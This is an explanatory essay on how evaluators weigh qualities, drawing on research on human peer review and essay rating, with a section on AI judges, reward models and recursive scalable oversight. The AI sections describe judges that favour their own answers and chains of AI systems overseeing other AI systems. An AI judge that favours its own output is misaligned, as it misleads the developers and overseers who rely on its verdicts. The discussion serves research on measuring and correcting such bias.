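# How an Evaluator's Training Shapes Which Qualities It Rewards

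## What it means to weigh qualities differently

An evaluator is a person or system that judges the quality of a piece of work. Teachers mark essays, referees review papers for journals, and panel members score grant applications. In the past few years, language models have begun to judge work too. An AI judge is a language model, or a model derived from one, that scores or compares pieces of work. Developers use AI judges to rank competing models, check output and help train new models. A piece of work usually has several qualities, such as novelty, rigour and clarity, and the evaluator has to combine them into one verdict. Evaluators do this differently, and some of the difference may come from their training, which for a person means education, field and practice in judging.

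Commensuration is the step from many qualities to one verdict. *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (Lee, 2015) describes how it works at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH reviewers give a grant proposal separate scores for its significance, its innovation, its approach (roughly, its methods), its investigators and the resources of their institution. Then they give one overall score on a nine-point scale. Their instructions are to "weigh the different criteria as they see fit". Lee notes that reviewers weigh the criteria differently even when they get identical instructions.

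*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 AI judges, calls the two parts of a verdict of this kind perception and prioritization. Perception is the evaluator's judgment of which work has more of a given quality. Two referees who disagree about whether a paper is novel differ in perception. Prioritization is how the evaluator combines those judgments into a verdict. If the referees agree that the paper is novel and sloppy but disagree about whether to publish it, they differ in prioritization.

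### A verdict as a weighted sum

The simplest model of prioritization gives each criterion (each quality on which the evaluator judges the work) a weight, and adds up:

overall score = sum of (criterion weight × judgment on that criterion)

Suppose paper P scores 8 out of 10 on novelty and 5 on rigour, and paper Q scores 5 on novelty and 8 on rigour. Evaluator A gives novelty a weight of 0.6 and rigour 0.4:

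- P: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8
- Q: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2

Evaluator B reverses these weights, so P gets 6.2, Q gets 6.8, and B prefers Q. A and B gave each paper the same score on each criterion and differ only in how they weight the criteria.

P and Q tie at 6.5 when the weights are equal, so that is where the winner changes. The tipping point differs for other pairs. If Q had scored 9 on rigour, P would need a novelty weight above about 0.57 to win, so two evaluators with novelty weights of 0.55 and 0.60 would disagree about this pair, though they would agree about most submissions. A paper with 8 on both criteria beats P and Q under any positive weights. Weights decide the outcome only when each paper is better on a different quality, so members of a panel that mostly sees papers that are good all round or bad all round could hold very different weights without noticing.

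AI judges often compare two pieces of work instead of scoring each one, and the same weights then apply to the differences between the two. P is 3 points ahead on novelty and 3 behind on rigour, so evaluator A favours P by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. Cao and colleagues put a sum like this through a logistic function, which converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and look for the weights that best predict which response a judge will choose.

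Hug (2023), in *How do referees integrate evaluation criteria into their overall judgment?*, set out an alternative to the weighted sum, in which referees use many different criteria, weigh them afresh for each case and combine them in a complex, non-mechanical way. Cao and colleagues fitted weighted sums to AI judges, with one weight for each of 87 qualities, and these predicted about 82% of the judges' own choices. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so this is a good result for such a crude model, but it leaves nearly one choice in five unexplained.

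As Cao and colleagues point out, the fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. A judge may well weigh a quality differently from one question to the next, or count one quality only when another is present. Some rules do not fit the model at all. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2021) describes the AI conference AAAI 2013, whose chairs wanted exciting but imperfect papers. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and 1 on none. Under that rule, a paper with one 5 and seven 2s is a strong accept, whichever criterion the 5 is on, and a paper with 4s throughout is not. No single set of positive weights can reproduce this. Many reviewers ignored the instruction. Noothigattu and colleagues went on to learn a common rule from reviewers' own scores, assuming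 only that a paper at least as good as another on every criterion should get at least as good a verdict.

### Other reasons two evaluators disagree

B preferred Q because B cares more about rigour. Other evaluators could have reached the same verdict with exactly A's weights.

| How the evaluator differs from A | Score of P | Score of Q | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference (novelty 0.6, rigour 0.4) | 6.8 | 6.2 | P |
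| Weights: novelty 0.4, rigour 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | Q |
| Severity: 2 points lower on everything | 4.8 | 4.2 | P |
| Knowledge: knows P's idea is old, gives it 4 for novelty | 4.4 | 6.2 | Q |
| Favouritism: wrote Q, adds a point to it | 6.8 | 7.2 | Q |
| Random error: a bad morning costs P a point | 5.8 | 6.2 | Q |

Q ranks first in four of the rows, so we cannot identify which of the four causes was responsible from a single verdict. Distinguishing them takes repeated judgments, separate scores for each criterion, or an outside comparison.

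Severity is an evaluator's tendency to score everything low or high. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), a survey of human rating errors, defines it relative to either a group of other raters or a set of benchmark scores, and reports that specialists generally consider it the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. Severity does not change the order of P and Q if the same evaluator scores both, but it matters a great deal when there is a pass mark or when different evaluators score P and Q. AI judges differ widely in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, the most and least severe of twelve judges differed by 219 points on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian exam, a gap that could exist even between judges with identical criterion weights.

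Eckes also describes the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a piece influences the score for every criterion. This is a bigger problem than severity for measuring weights, because if a rater's novelty and rigour scores always rise and fall together, we can't tell which of them affected the verdict.

Random error is easier to detect, at least in principle, because the same evaluator can be given the same two papers again. The effects of mood should average out over repeated readings, while a difference in weights should remain. In *Noise*, a summary of the book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this random variation occasion noise. They distinguish it from level noise, which is differences in severity, and pattern noise, which is stable differences in how judges rank cases. Pattern noise reflects a person's values and tastes, and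 they find that it is the largest of the three in many settings. Differences in criterion weights are one source of pattern noise, and a judge's sympathy for a particular sort of defendant is another.

Better knowledge affects ratings by changing what an evaluator perceives. The evaluator in the table who marks P down has the same priorities as A but has read more. In practice, better-informed evaluators also tend to be more partial. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the gain from expertise at least made up for the harm from bias. Experts of equal knowledge can also perceive a paper differently. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, observes that the taste for novelty appears in medicine as a preference for trials that favour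 a new therapy, and among social and behavioural scientists as a preference for new effects over replications. Lee cites Australian Research Council figures in which the reliability of a single reviewer's score, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology. Differences in severity and chance will account for part of this disagreement. Still, A and B are a convenient special case because they agree on every criterion score, which human reviewers seldom come close to doing.

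Favouritism towards one's own work is the hardest of these to isolate in AI judges, because a model that writes better answers should prefer its own more often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted outside judgment of the same answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead have two benchmark models score a large set of answers on a ten-point scale, and treat two answers to the same question as equally good if their scores are within a quarter of a point of each other. They then measure how often a judge picks its own answer from such pairs, and subtract a baseline built from comparisons that exclude the judge's own answers.

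That baseline is meant to remove general preferences of style, which are easy to mistake for favouritism. Suppose training has taught a model both to write long answers and to reward them. It will prefer its own answers to short ones, but it will rate another model's long answer just as highly, so it isn't favouring itself. Its preference comes from how it weights the criteria, and correcting that would require a different remedy from correcting favouritism.

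### When a different weighting is a mistake

Nothing in the arithmetic makes A right and B wrong. Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher and historian of science, made a similar point about scientific theories in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He lists five qualities of a good theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and argues that scientists who accept all five can still legitimately choose different theories, because the criteria are imprecise and conflict with one another. Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can favor one theory on some questions and its rival on others. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the older phlogiston theory had hardly addressed, but only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. A chemist who cared only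 about accuracy still had to decide where accuracy mattered more. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, gives a formal version of Kuhn's position that weighting the criteria differently can lead to different but rational choices.

Calling a weighting an error requires a standard. Lee discusses two. One is impartiality, which a reviewer violates by weighing rigour more heavily when the author belongs to a group the reviewer distrusts. The other is the purpose of the review. The NIH says it wants to foster innovative research, yet in an analysis of 32,546 applications from 2010, the overall score changed by 6.7 points for each point on approach and by only 1.4 for each point on innovation. Lee concedes that those sizes are odd for a nine-point scale; the informative part is the ratio, nearly five to one. Lee argues that innovation counts for too little given the NIH's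 stated goal. An agency that wanted only safe projects might find the same weighting acceptable.

When evaluators weigh qualities differently, the results can be unfair to individuals even if no evaluator has made a mistake. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. A defendant given the longer sentence could reasonably object, even if both judges had defensible priorities. But differences in weighting may also benefit a community. Lee allows that science might reach its aims faster with a suitable mix of partial reviewers than with uniformly impartial ones.

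As Cao and colleagues put it, better perception does not specify whose standards an AI judge should follow. If a developer has said that rigour should count for more than novelty, a judge with A's weights is wrong by a measurable amount. Without a stated priority like this, an audit can show only that the judge differs from some other judge.

### AI judges, reward models and recursive oversight

In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a language model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of material. This material includes examples of good answers and preference data, which are pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The resulting model can sometimes serve as an AI judge if it is simply shown two answers and asked which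 is better, though developers also fine-tune models specially for judging. Pretraining, fine-tuning and preference data together make up an AI judge's training history, and any of them could in principle affect its criterion weights.

A reward model is a more specialised kind of judge. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from the problem that people often know what they want from a system but cannot write it as a formula. They propose learning the formula from interaction with the user, then training the system to score highly on it by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. For language models, developers usually build the judge from an existing language model, called the base model, by training it on preference data until it gives the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. They then train another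 model to raise the score its own answers receive.

The preference data record which answer was preferred, but not why. If the people labelling the pairs mostly choose papers like P over papers like Q, a reward model that fits their choices will put novelty above rigour, even though nobody stated that priority. AI judges can also supply the labels, and Yang and colleagues list reward modelling among the established uses of such judges.

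Human supervisors cannot read everything that fast systems produce, and they may not understand all of what they read. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays reliable once models reach broadly human-level performance. One proposal from Leike and colleagues is recursive reward modelling, which arranges oversight in layers. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a first agent that learns purely from human feedback and then helps provide the feedback for training a second agent on harder tasks. The second helps with a third, and so on. The authority of every layer is supposed to rest on human judgment at the bottom. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studies a related scheme in which trusted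 models oversee stronger ones, which become the trusted models of the next round.

Recursive oversight, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which AI systems help judge or train other AI systems, some of which go on to judge others. A single step, in which one model is trained on an AI judge's preferences, is common practice. Chaining several such steps together is still at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

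An evaluator's training matters to this kind of oversight only if two conditions hold. First, the training must shape how the evaluator weights its criteria, not only its severity, its knowledge or its bias toward its own work. Second, those weights must carry over to the models the evaluator helps train, so that a reward model with A's priorities produces a writer of papers like P and, perhaps a round later, another judge that prefers them. Evidence for the first condition is not evidence for the second, because everything else in the next model's training could dilute the weights.

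People usually correct for one-sided judges by using a panel. If the scores of A and B are averaged, P and Q tie at 6.5. But if ten evaluators all have A's weights, P still wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If the intended weights were equal, those ten evaluators have a shared lean, meaning that they all depart from the intended criterion weights in the same way. Adding an eleventh evaluator of the same kind doesn't correct it.

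## Patterns in the scores and stated criteria of human evaluators

Adding evaluators to a panel cannot correct a preference they all share, so it matters whether evaluators fall into groups that weigh qualities similarly, and whether those groups correspond to their training. Researchers have looked for such groups among people who mark essays and language tests, and among scholars who review grant proposals. Some infer what evaluators value from the scores they gave, while others ask them directly.

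### Schools of thought among essay readers

The best-known study is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. In it, 53 distinguished readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They received no criteria, because the study was meant to show how educated people differ when nobody tells them what to look for.

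The 53 readers differed a great deal in their grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would mean that one reader's grades did not help predict the other's. Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. This spread adds little to the correlation, because two readers who correlate at 0.31 share roughly a third of the variation in their grades, and the grades of 53 readers who differ that much will cover most of a nine-point scale.

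To see whether the disagreement had any structure, Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, which explains a large table of correlations by a few underlying variables, or factors. Psychologists mostly apply it to tests, looking for abilities that make people who do well on one test do well on another. Here the readers take the place of the tests. Each pair of readers has a correlation across the papers, which makes 1,378 correlations for 53 readers, and the analyst looks for a small number of factors that would produce them. In a simple version with one school per reader:

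reader's grade = (general loading × paper's general merit) + (school loading × paper's appeal to that school) + remainder

A loading is the strength of the link between a reader and a factor. If the factors are unrelated and everything is on a standard scale, the correlation between two readers is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Two readers who each load 0.5 on general merit, and share nothing else, correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both also load 0.5 on the same school, their correlation rises to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. A reader from another school with the same general loading still correlates at 0.25 with each of them. The analyst starts with the correlations and works back to the loadings. Many sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations equally well, so the analyst has to choose the set that is easiest to interpret.

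According to Cai (2012), in *Weighting Patterns and Rater Variability in an English as a Foreign Language Speaking Test*, the readers wrote comments as they graded, and Diederich and colleagues sorted these into 55 categories under seven headings to work out what each school of thought valued. They arrived at five schools, whose main concerns were ideas, form, style, mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like) and wording.

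Factor analysis of overall grades can't separate how much readers value a quality from how they judge whether a paper has it. These five factors may be five sets of criterion weights, but readers who share an idea of good style will also agree about stylish papers, even if they give style no more weight than anyone else does.

The schools did not simply match the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, whereas lawyers with a strong legal standard of their own would have agreed best with other lawyers. The professions could still have had weaker standards of their own. The average correlation between readers in the same field ranged from 0.22 for business executives to 0.41 for English teachers, so the teachers were much steadier graders. If executives and teachers had shared a single standard and differed only in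 how consistently they applied it, an executive and a teacher would correlate at about 0.30 (the square root of 0.22 × 0.41), which is higher than the correlation between two executives. Differences in consistency alone can therefore produce this pattern, and they could also hide a modest difference between professions.

ETS researchers had tried the method eleven years earlier on a smaller scale. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed the grades that 20 readers gave 38 essays. They found one large general factor, which indicated considerable agreement, and three weak group factors. These hinted at schools of thought, but the researchers warned that the groupings might be due to chance. The warning was sensible because chance correlations are larger in small samples. Two readers whose grades are unrelated will typically show a correlation of about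 0.16, positive or negative, with 38 essays, compared with about 0.06 with 300. With so few essays, the 190 correlations among 20 readers will almost certainly include a few accidental clusters.

### Measuring one rater's weights

A researcher can separate how raters weight criteria from how they perceive a performance by fixing the criterion scores in advance and asking raters only for an overall score. Cai did this with 126 college teachers in China, all of whom marked a national speaking test for students majoring in English. A computer generated 120 imaginary test-takers, giving each a random score from 1 to 9 on five criteria: relevance to the topic, richness of content, organisation, grammar and vocabulary, and pronunciation and intonation. The teachers saw each test-taker's five scores as a bar chart and gave an overall score on a 100-point scale. Most took 15 to 20 seconds per test-taker.

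Real students with good grammar often have good pronunciation too, which obscures how much weight a rater gives each, as the halo effect does. Cai avoided this problem by giving invented students random scores, so terrible pronunciation with perfect grammar was as likely as any other combination. Every teacher saw the same scores.

For each teacher, Cai ran a regression, which finds the weights that come closest to reproducing that teacher's 120 verdicts. A formula that the psychologist Paul Hoffman proposed in 1960 then turns these into shares that add up to 1:

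relative weight = (regression weight × correlation between criterion and verdict) ÷ R²

The regression weights are standardised, and R² is the proportion of variation in the teacher's verdicts explained by the five scores. The shares exaggerate differences between criteria compared with the weights in a simple sum. When the criteria are unrelated, each criterion's correlation with the verdict equals its regression weight, so the formula effectively squares the weight. Evaluator A in the earlier example, with weights of 0.6 on novelty and 0.4 on rigour, would have shares of about 0.69 and 0.31.

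The weighted sum did well for most teachers. The average R² was 0.78, although for one teacher it was only 0.40. On average, relevance and richness of content each had a relative weight of 0.28, pronunciation and intonation 0.17, grammar and vocabulary 0.15 and organisation 0.12. Cai then used cluster analysis, which puts raters with similar weights into the same group, and settled on three types:

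| Type | Raters | Relevance | Richness | Organisation | Grammar | Pronunciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 82 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Form-oriented | 24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Content-oriented | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average form-oriented rater gives pronunciation nearly four times as much weight as the average content-oriented rater does. The evidence for the types themselves is weaker. "Relevance-oriented" would be a more accurate name for the content-oriented raters, since they gave richness less weight than the balanced raters did. An earlier analysis with a different clustering method had produced a content-oriented group of 33 raters who gave richness an unusually high weight (0.45) and relevance an unremarkable one (0.27). In that analysis, four types fitted almost as well as three. Cai places the types along a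 continuum from form to content, with borderline cases between them, and this seems a better description than three separate kinds of people.

Judging a bar chart also differs from judging speech, so Cai had 21 of the teachers listen to recordings of five real test-takers, score them in stages and explain each score. Form-oriented raters devoted 38% of their comments to pronunciation and 27% to content. Content-oriented raters devoted 26% to pronunciation and 39% to content, though only two of the 21 teachers were in this group. The weights from the bar charts corresponded to what the raters attended to when they listened.

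The recordings also showed, as the bar charts could not, that some raters' strong priority for one quality affected how they perceived another. One form-oriented rater took five points off a speaker's content score partly because the speaker's sentence patterns lacked variety, which is a matter of grammar. Another gave a slow speaker a low content score, reasoning that nobody could convey enough information at that speed. A panel chair who saw only the separate scores would conclude that the speaker had little to say.

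In practice, raters' weights were related to their severity. When 33 raters scored real tests, the form-oriented raters were the most severe of the three types and the content-oriented raters were the most lenient.

### Raters who are harsh on one criterion

A researcher can also ask raters for their weights directly. In a 2008 study that Cai describes, Thomas Eckes, a specialist in language testing, asked raters how important they considered each of nine criteria, then grouped the raters into types based on their answers. Answering these questions takes raters far less time than scoring 120 profiles, but the accuracy of the results depends on how well raters know their own habits.

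Eckes's earlier study, *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (2005), analysed real scores from a German test for foreign university applicants. Twenty-nine raters scored essays by 1,359 examinees, with two raters for each essay. They used three criteria: global impression, treatment of the task and linguistic realisation. On each criterion, a rater could award one of three levels or judge the essay to be below the lowest.

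The method, many-facet Rasch measurement, treats a score as the outcome of a contest between the examinee's ability and several obstacles. For any two neighbouring levels on the scale, the model is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = examinee's proficiency − rater's severity − criterion's difficulty − threshold for level k on that criterion

P_k is the probability that the examinee gets level k, and P_(k−1) the probability of the level below. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of getting the higher level instead of the lower, measured in logits. The terms on the right are also in logits, so the analyst can compare a rater's severity directly with a criterion's difficulty. Because raters share examinees, the analyst can estimate all the terms together and tell a harsh rater from one who happened to get weak essays.

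The most and least severe raters were 4.26 logits apart, about a third of the spread in examinees' ability. The odds of a favourable rating were about 70 times as high with the most lenient rater as with the most severe. The raters were experienced teachers whom the test's organisers had selected, trained and monitored. After correcting for severity, Eckes found that 183 examinees should have received a different level.

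Under the model, a severe rater is equally severe on every criterion. To test this, Eckes compared the score the model predicted for each combination of rater and criterion with the score the rater gave. A consistent gap, such as a generally lenient rater being harsher than expected on language, is a rater-by-criterion interaction. Of the 87 combinations, 37.9% had statistically significant gaps, compared with only 3.6% of the combinations of rater and examinee.

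The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks from these two numbers. A rater scored each examinee on only three criteria but scored each criterion on an average of nearly 90 essays, so a small bias on a criterion is much easier to detect than a small bias about an examinee. A fairer comparison is with Eckes's test of whether raters were unexpectedly harsh on men or on women. Each combination of rater and gender pools even more scores, yet only one of the 58 combinations stood out. The raters did treat the criteria less evenly than they treated men and women.

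This unevenness is different from a criterion weight. Suppose a reviewer takes a point off everyone's rigour score, so paper P drops from 5 to 4 and paper Q from 8 to 7. Q is still three points ahead on rigour, so with any fixed set of weights the order of the two papers doesn't change. A larger weight on rigour would make those three points count for more. Severity and weight may still be related. In Cai's study, the form-oriented raters gave pronunciation the most weight and were also unexpectedly severe on it, perhaps because raters are harder to please on the things they care about. But the same raters were unexpectedly lenient on grammar and vocabulary, which they weighted slightly above average, so weights can't be reliably inferred from severity.

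### What scholars say they value

Evidence about what reviewers prioritize in research proposals comes mainly from asking them. *Do peers share the same criteria for assessing grant applications?* (Hug and Ochsner, 2021) reports a late 2015 survey of humanities scholars at Swiss universities, which 938 of the 2,609 scholars invited completed. Each rated 23 criteria for assessing applications from doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

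Hug and Ochsner analysed 866 of the responses with a form of latent class analysis, which assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups whose members rate the criteria in similar ways. The software keeps splitting groups in two as long as the gain in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra complexity. Hug and Ochsner kept five classes. Members of one class, 22% of the sample, were very likely to endorse ten criteria, which concern gaps in existing knowledge, feasibility, rigour, clear presentation, academic relevance and the applicant's competence. Members of another class, 20% of the sample, endorsed the same ten and eight more, five of which concern originality. Hug and Ochsner call the set of ten the core consensus and the set of eighteen the broad consensus. Two further classes showed weaker versions of the same patterns, and the last class was lukewarm about most criteria.

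In all five classes, sound argumentation and comprehensibility ranked at or near the top, while societal relevance and letters of recommendation ranked at the bottom. The most interesting disagreement was about originality. The core group rated it clearly lower than the broad group did, but did not reject it.

| Class | Share of sample | Have tenure | Have reviewed grants | In languages and literatures | In law |
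|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core consensus | 22% | 54% | 71% | 40% | 17% |
| Broad consensus | 20% | 40% | 61% | 37% | 18% |
| Close to core | 18% | 38% | 54% | 31% | 27% |
| Close to broad | 30% | 34% | 47% | 50% | 14% |
| Far from either | 10% | 26% | 47% | 41% | 20% |

Lawyers and literary scholars were about equally common in the core and the broad consensus. Field made a difference only between the two fainter classes, where literary scholars leaned toward the version with originality and lawyers toward the version without. Age and tenure mainly distinguished the lukewarm class from the rest, and their differences between the core and broad classes were too small to rule out chance. Neither field nor seniority clearly predicted whether a scholar puts originality on a par with rigour, which is the question that bears most directly on criterion weights. Hug and Ochsner suggest instead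 that the core group may consider research too unpredictable for a proposal's promised contribution to be worth judging.

The survey also let respondents strongly agree with all 23 criteria, which involves no trade-off. Much of the difference between the five classes is in how readily their members agree with any criterion, and Hug and Ochsner acknowledge that some of this could come from how people habitually answer questionnaires. They still predict that panels will favour feasibility and rigour over originality, because research on group decisions has found that the preferences most members share have the most influence. This would fit the NIH scores in Lee's work, where approach far outweighed innovation.

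Two reviewers who both prize originality may be looking for different things. For *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* (2004), Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard interviewed members of funding panels in five American fellowship competitions, usually within weeks of the panel's final meeting. They asked the panelists why particular proposals had won or lost, and how they recognised excellence in their own work and that of colleagues and students. Sociologists of science had generally taken originality to mean new findings or new theories. Of the panelists' 217 descriptions of original work, only 9 were about new results and 40 about theory. The largest group, 67, were about a new approach, such as a fresh question or an unfamiliar perspective on a well-known subject. The rest were about topics, data, methods and neglected regions or periods.

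The types of originality that evaluators valued varied by discipline. Humanists and historians favoured originality of approach, and humanists also valued new data. Social scientists mentioned original methods most often but spread their praise over more types. A historian and a political scientist could therefore give novelty the same weight and still disagree about which proposal deserved it. In the first section's terms, this is a difference in perception, which a regression on overall "novelty" scores would miss.

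Guetzkow and colleagues counted what panelists mentioned, which doesn't exactly measure what they valued. If history proposals differ mostly in approach, historians will talk mostly about approach. The interviews were also mainly about proposals for research that hadn't been done yet, which partly explains why so few panelists praised results.

### Does training cause the differences?

These studies do not establish that legal training makes people read like lawyers, or that historical training leads people to define originality as a new approach, because nobody in them was assigned to a profession at random. A student who already enjoys tidy argument may choose law for that reason, and might have graded essays in much the same way before studying it. People also leave fields whose standards they dislike, so even a perfect match between field and priorities would not show whether the training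 or the priorities came first.

Differences by seniority are also hard to interpret. Hug and Ochsner think that younger scholars may gradually absorb the norms of their elders. They also note that promotion may favor scholars who already share their elders' criteria, or that reviewers may pick up the criteria that funding agencies prescribe. Since the survey took place only once, it also can't distinguish the effect of a long career from the effect of having started one in the 1970s.

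Reviewers pay little attention to instructions, which is the best sign that their priorities exist before the task at hand. Only one of the five programmes that Guetzkow and colleagues studied mentioned originality in its guidelines, yet almost every panelist cared about it, and few could readily recall what the guidelines said. Hug and Ochsner cite a similar finding about the journal *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers not to consider novelty or significance, but whose reviewers commented on them anyway in 77% of the reports sampled. Reviewers could have acquired their criteria in graduate school, from colleagues or from reviews of their own work, all of which count as training in a broad sense, but they could also have had some of these criteria all along.

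The priorities that evaluators state are a decent but imperfect guide to the weights they use. All ten form-oriented raters whom Cai interviewed named pronunciation as their first concern, consistent with the regressions. But so did two of the nine balanced raters, although pronunciation had an average weight of only 0.12 for that type. Hug and Ochsner measured what scholars prefer in general and did not observe any of them reviewing a proposal. A survey may therefore show the rough order of someone's priorities but not how much of one quality they would give up for another.

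It is also hard to attribute much of the difference among Cai's teachers to formal education. Nearly all of them had a master's degree, mostly in linguistics, language teaching, literature or translation. They taught the same subject in the same country, and they rated the invented profiles toward the end of a shared training session. Yet they weighted the criteria differently, with some caring mainly about relevance and others mainly about pronunciation.

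Group membership leaves much of the disagreement among readers unexplained. In the ETS study, Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half the variation in grades to random error or to the preferences of individual readers. General agreement about merit accounts for much of the rest. If unshared variation is a little over half and the typical correlation is 0.31, then by a rough calculation the five schools together account for about a fifth of the variation. Knowing a reader's school would slightly improve a guess about the reader's grades, and knowing only the reader's profession would presumably help less. Some of the individual variation may also come from training, since no two people have had the same teachers or read the same books, but comparisons between groups cannot detect this influence.

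To learn how training affects raters' judgments, researchers have to vary the training and compare the results. In one experiment, researchers taught novice raters the same essay rubric with its categories in two different orders.

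## Experiments on how expertise and training change human judgments

*The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* (Ballard, 2017) probably comes closest to testing in people whether training alters priorities. Ballard randomly divided 31 novice raters into two groups and trained them on rubrics that had the same categories and descriptions but listed the categories in opposite orders. Both groups then scored the same 20 essays. Five weeks later, they swapped rubrics, trained again and rescored the essays.

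Raters are supposed to give every category on such a rubric equal attention. Ballard found that a category's position affected how important raters said it was, how much of its description they could recall, how long they looked at it (measured by eye tracking) and how severely they scored it. The effects were strongest for the categories at the two ends of the sheet, and larger for some categories than for others.

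The raters didn't choose their rubric and each of them used both, so self-selection can't explain this effect as it might explain differences between professions. But they had the sheet in front of them as they rated, so some of the effect may have come from its layout rather than from anything they had learned. They also scored each category separately, so the experiment didn't measure whether a rater who now believes that organisation matters most would give it more weight in an overall verdict. Novices may also be unusually easy to influence.

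Years of work in a research field are a much longer form of training. Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to it, but they can randomly choose which proposals an expert judges.

### Proposals close to the evaluator's own field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school for early-stage ideas about endocrine (hormone-related) disease. It drew 150 proposals of about six pages, each by a single author. The top twelve won $2,500 each and a better chance in a second round worth $1 million.

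The 142 evaluators came in roughly equal numbers from three groups of faculty: those who had published on the disease, those who hadn't but had coauthored papers with someone who had, and those with no link to it. They had published an average of 101 papers each, so even the outsiders were accomplished medical researchers. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their impact on "disease care, patients, or research", making 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs in total. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them, and authors didn't know who judged theirs.

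To measure distance, a librarian tagged each proposal with the standard subject terms that index medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the terms on each evaluator's own publications and ranked all the pairs from 0 (closest) to 1 (most distant). They then fitted this model:

score = β × distance + proposal effect + evaluator effect + error

The proposal effect captures whatever influences all of a proposal's evaluators alike, including its true quality, which nobody can observe. The evaluator effect captures how harshly each evaluator scores in general. So β measures whether the same evaluator scores distant proposals more generously than close ones, after accounting for proposal quality.

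Proposals at the far end of the range did score nearly a point higher than those at the near end (β = 0.86, standard error 0.33). Without the evaluator effect, the estimate was 1.10, which is the paper's headline figure of 1.1 points of variation on a ten-point scale. Both estimates are large relative to the standard deviation of scores, which was 1.7 after removing the proposal and evaluator effects.

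Harsh reviewers happening to choose endocrinology can't explain this result, because the comparison is between each reviewer's own scores. However, closeness combines several factors. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) points out that a reviewer's expertise, standards and tastes vary together, so an experiment can't change one and hold the rest fixed.

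Boudreau and colleagues also asked what would happen if only the closest evaluator scored each proposal. The average proposal would have moved by 31.8 places out of 150. By comparison, two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Random error alone would also make one person's ranking differ a good deal from the average of fourteen people's. When the researchers tried to remove some of that error, the experts' ranking of the better proposals differed more from the group's, which suggests that the experts were responding to something real.

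Highly novel proposals scored lower too. The study measured novelty as the share of a proposal's pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in about 21 million indexed articles. Scores rose a little with modest novelty and fell sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals. Overall, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by an estimated 2.67 points.

The novelty result deserves much less confidence than the one about distance. Novelty is a feature of the proposal, so randomly assigning evaluators doesn't isolate its effect, and the researchers had to adjust for other features of the proposals and their authors. Without adjustments, the estimate was only −0.25, which chance could easily produce. They had the necessary data for 689 pairs, or roughly fifty proposals, which is not many for so many adjustments. Boudreau's later review treats the novelty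 finding as a description of how evaluators score, not as a causal effect.

### Why specialists might score lower

One possible reason is self-interest. Evaluators might mark down close proposals as rivals for money and attention, or mark them up to promote their own school of thought. Rivalry would fit the lower scores, but it should be strongest when the work is most similar, and scores fell steadily with closeness rather than dropping sharply for the closest proposals. Nearly all evaluators showed the pattern, and it didn't vary detectably with their seniority or gender. The penalty also wasn't detectably larger for proposals that were both close and novel, which should threaten evaluators most. Some of these tests were weak. The estimate for the combination of distance and novelty was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, which doesn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

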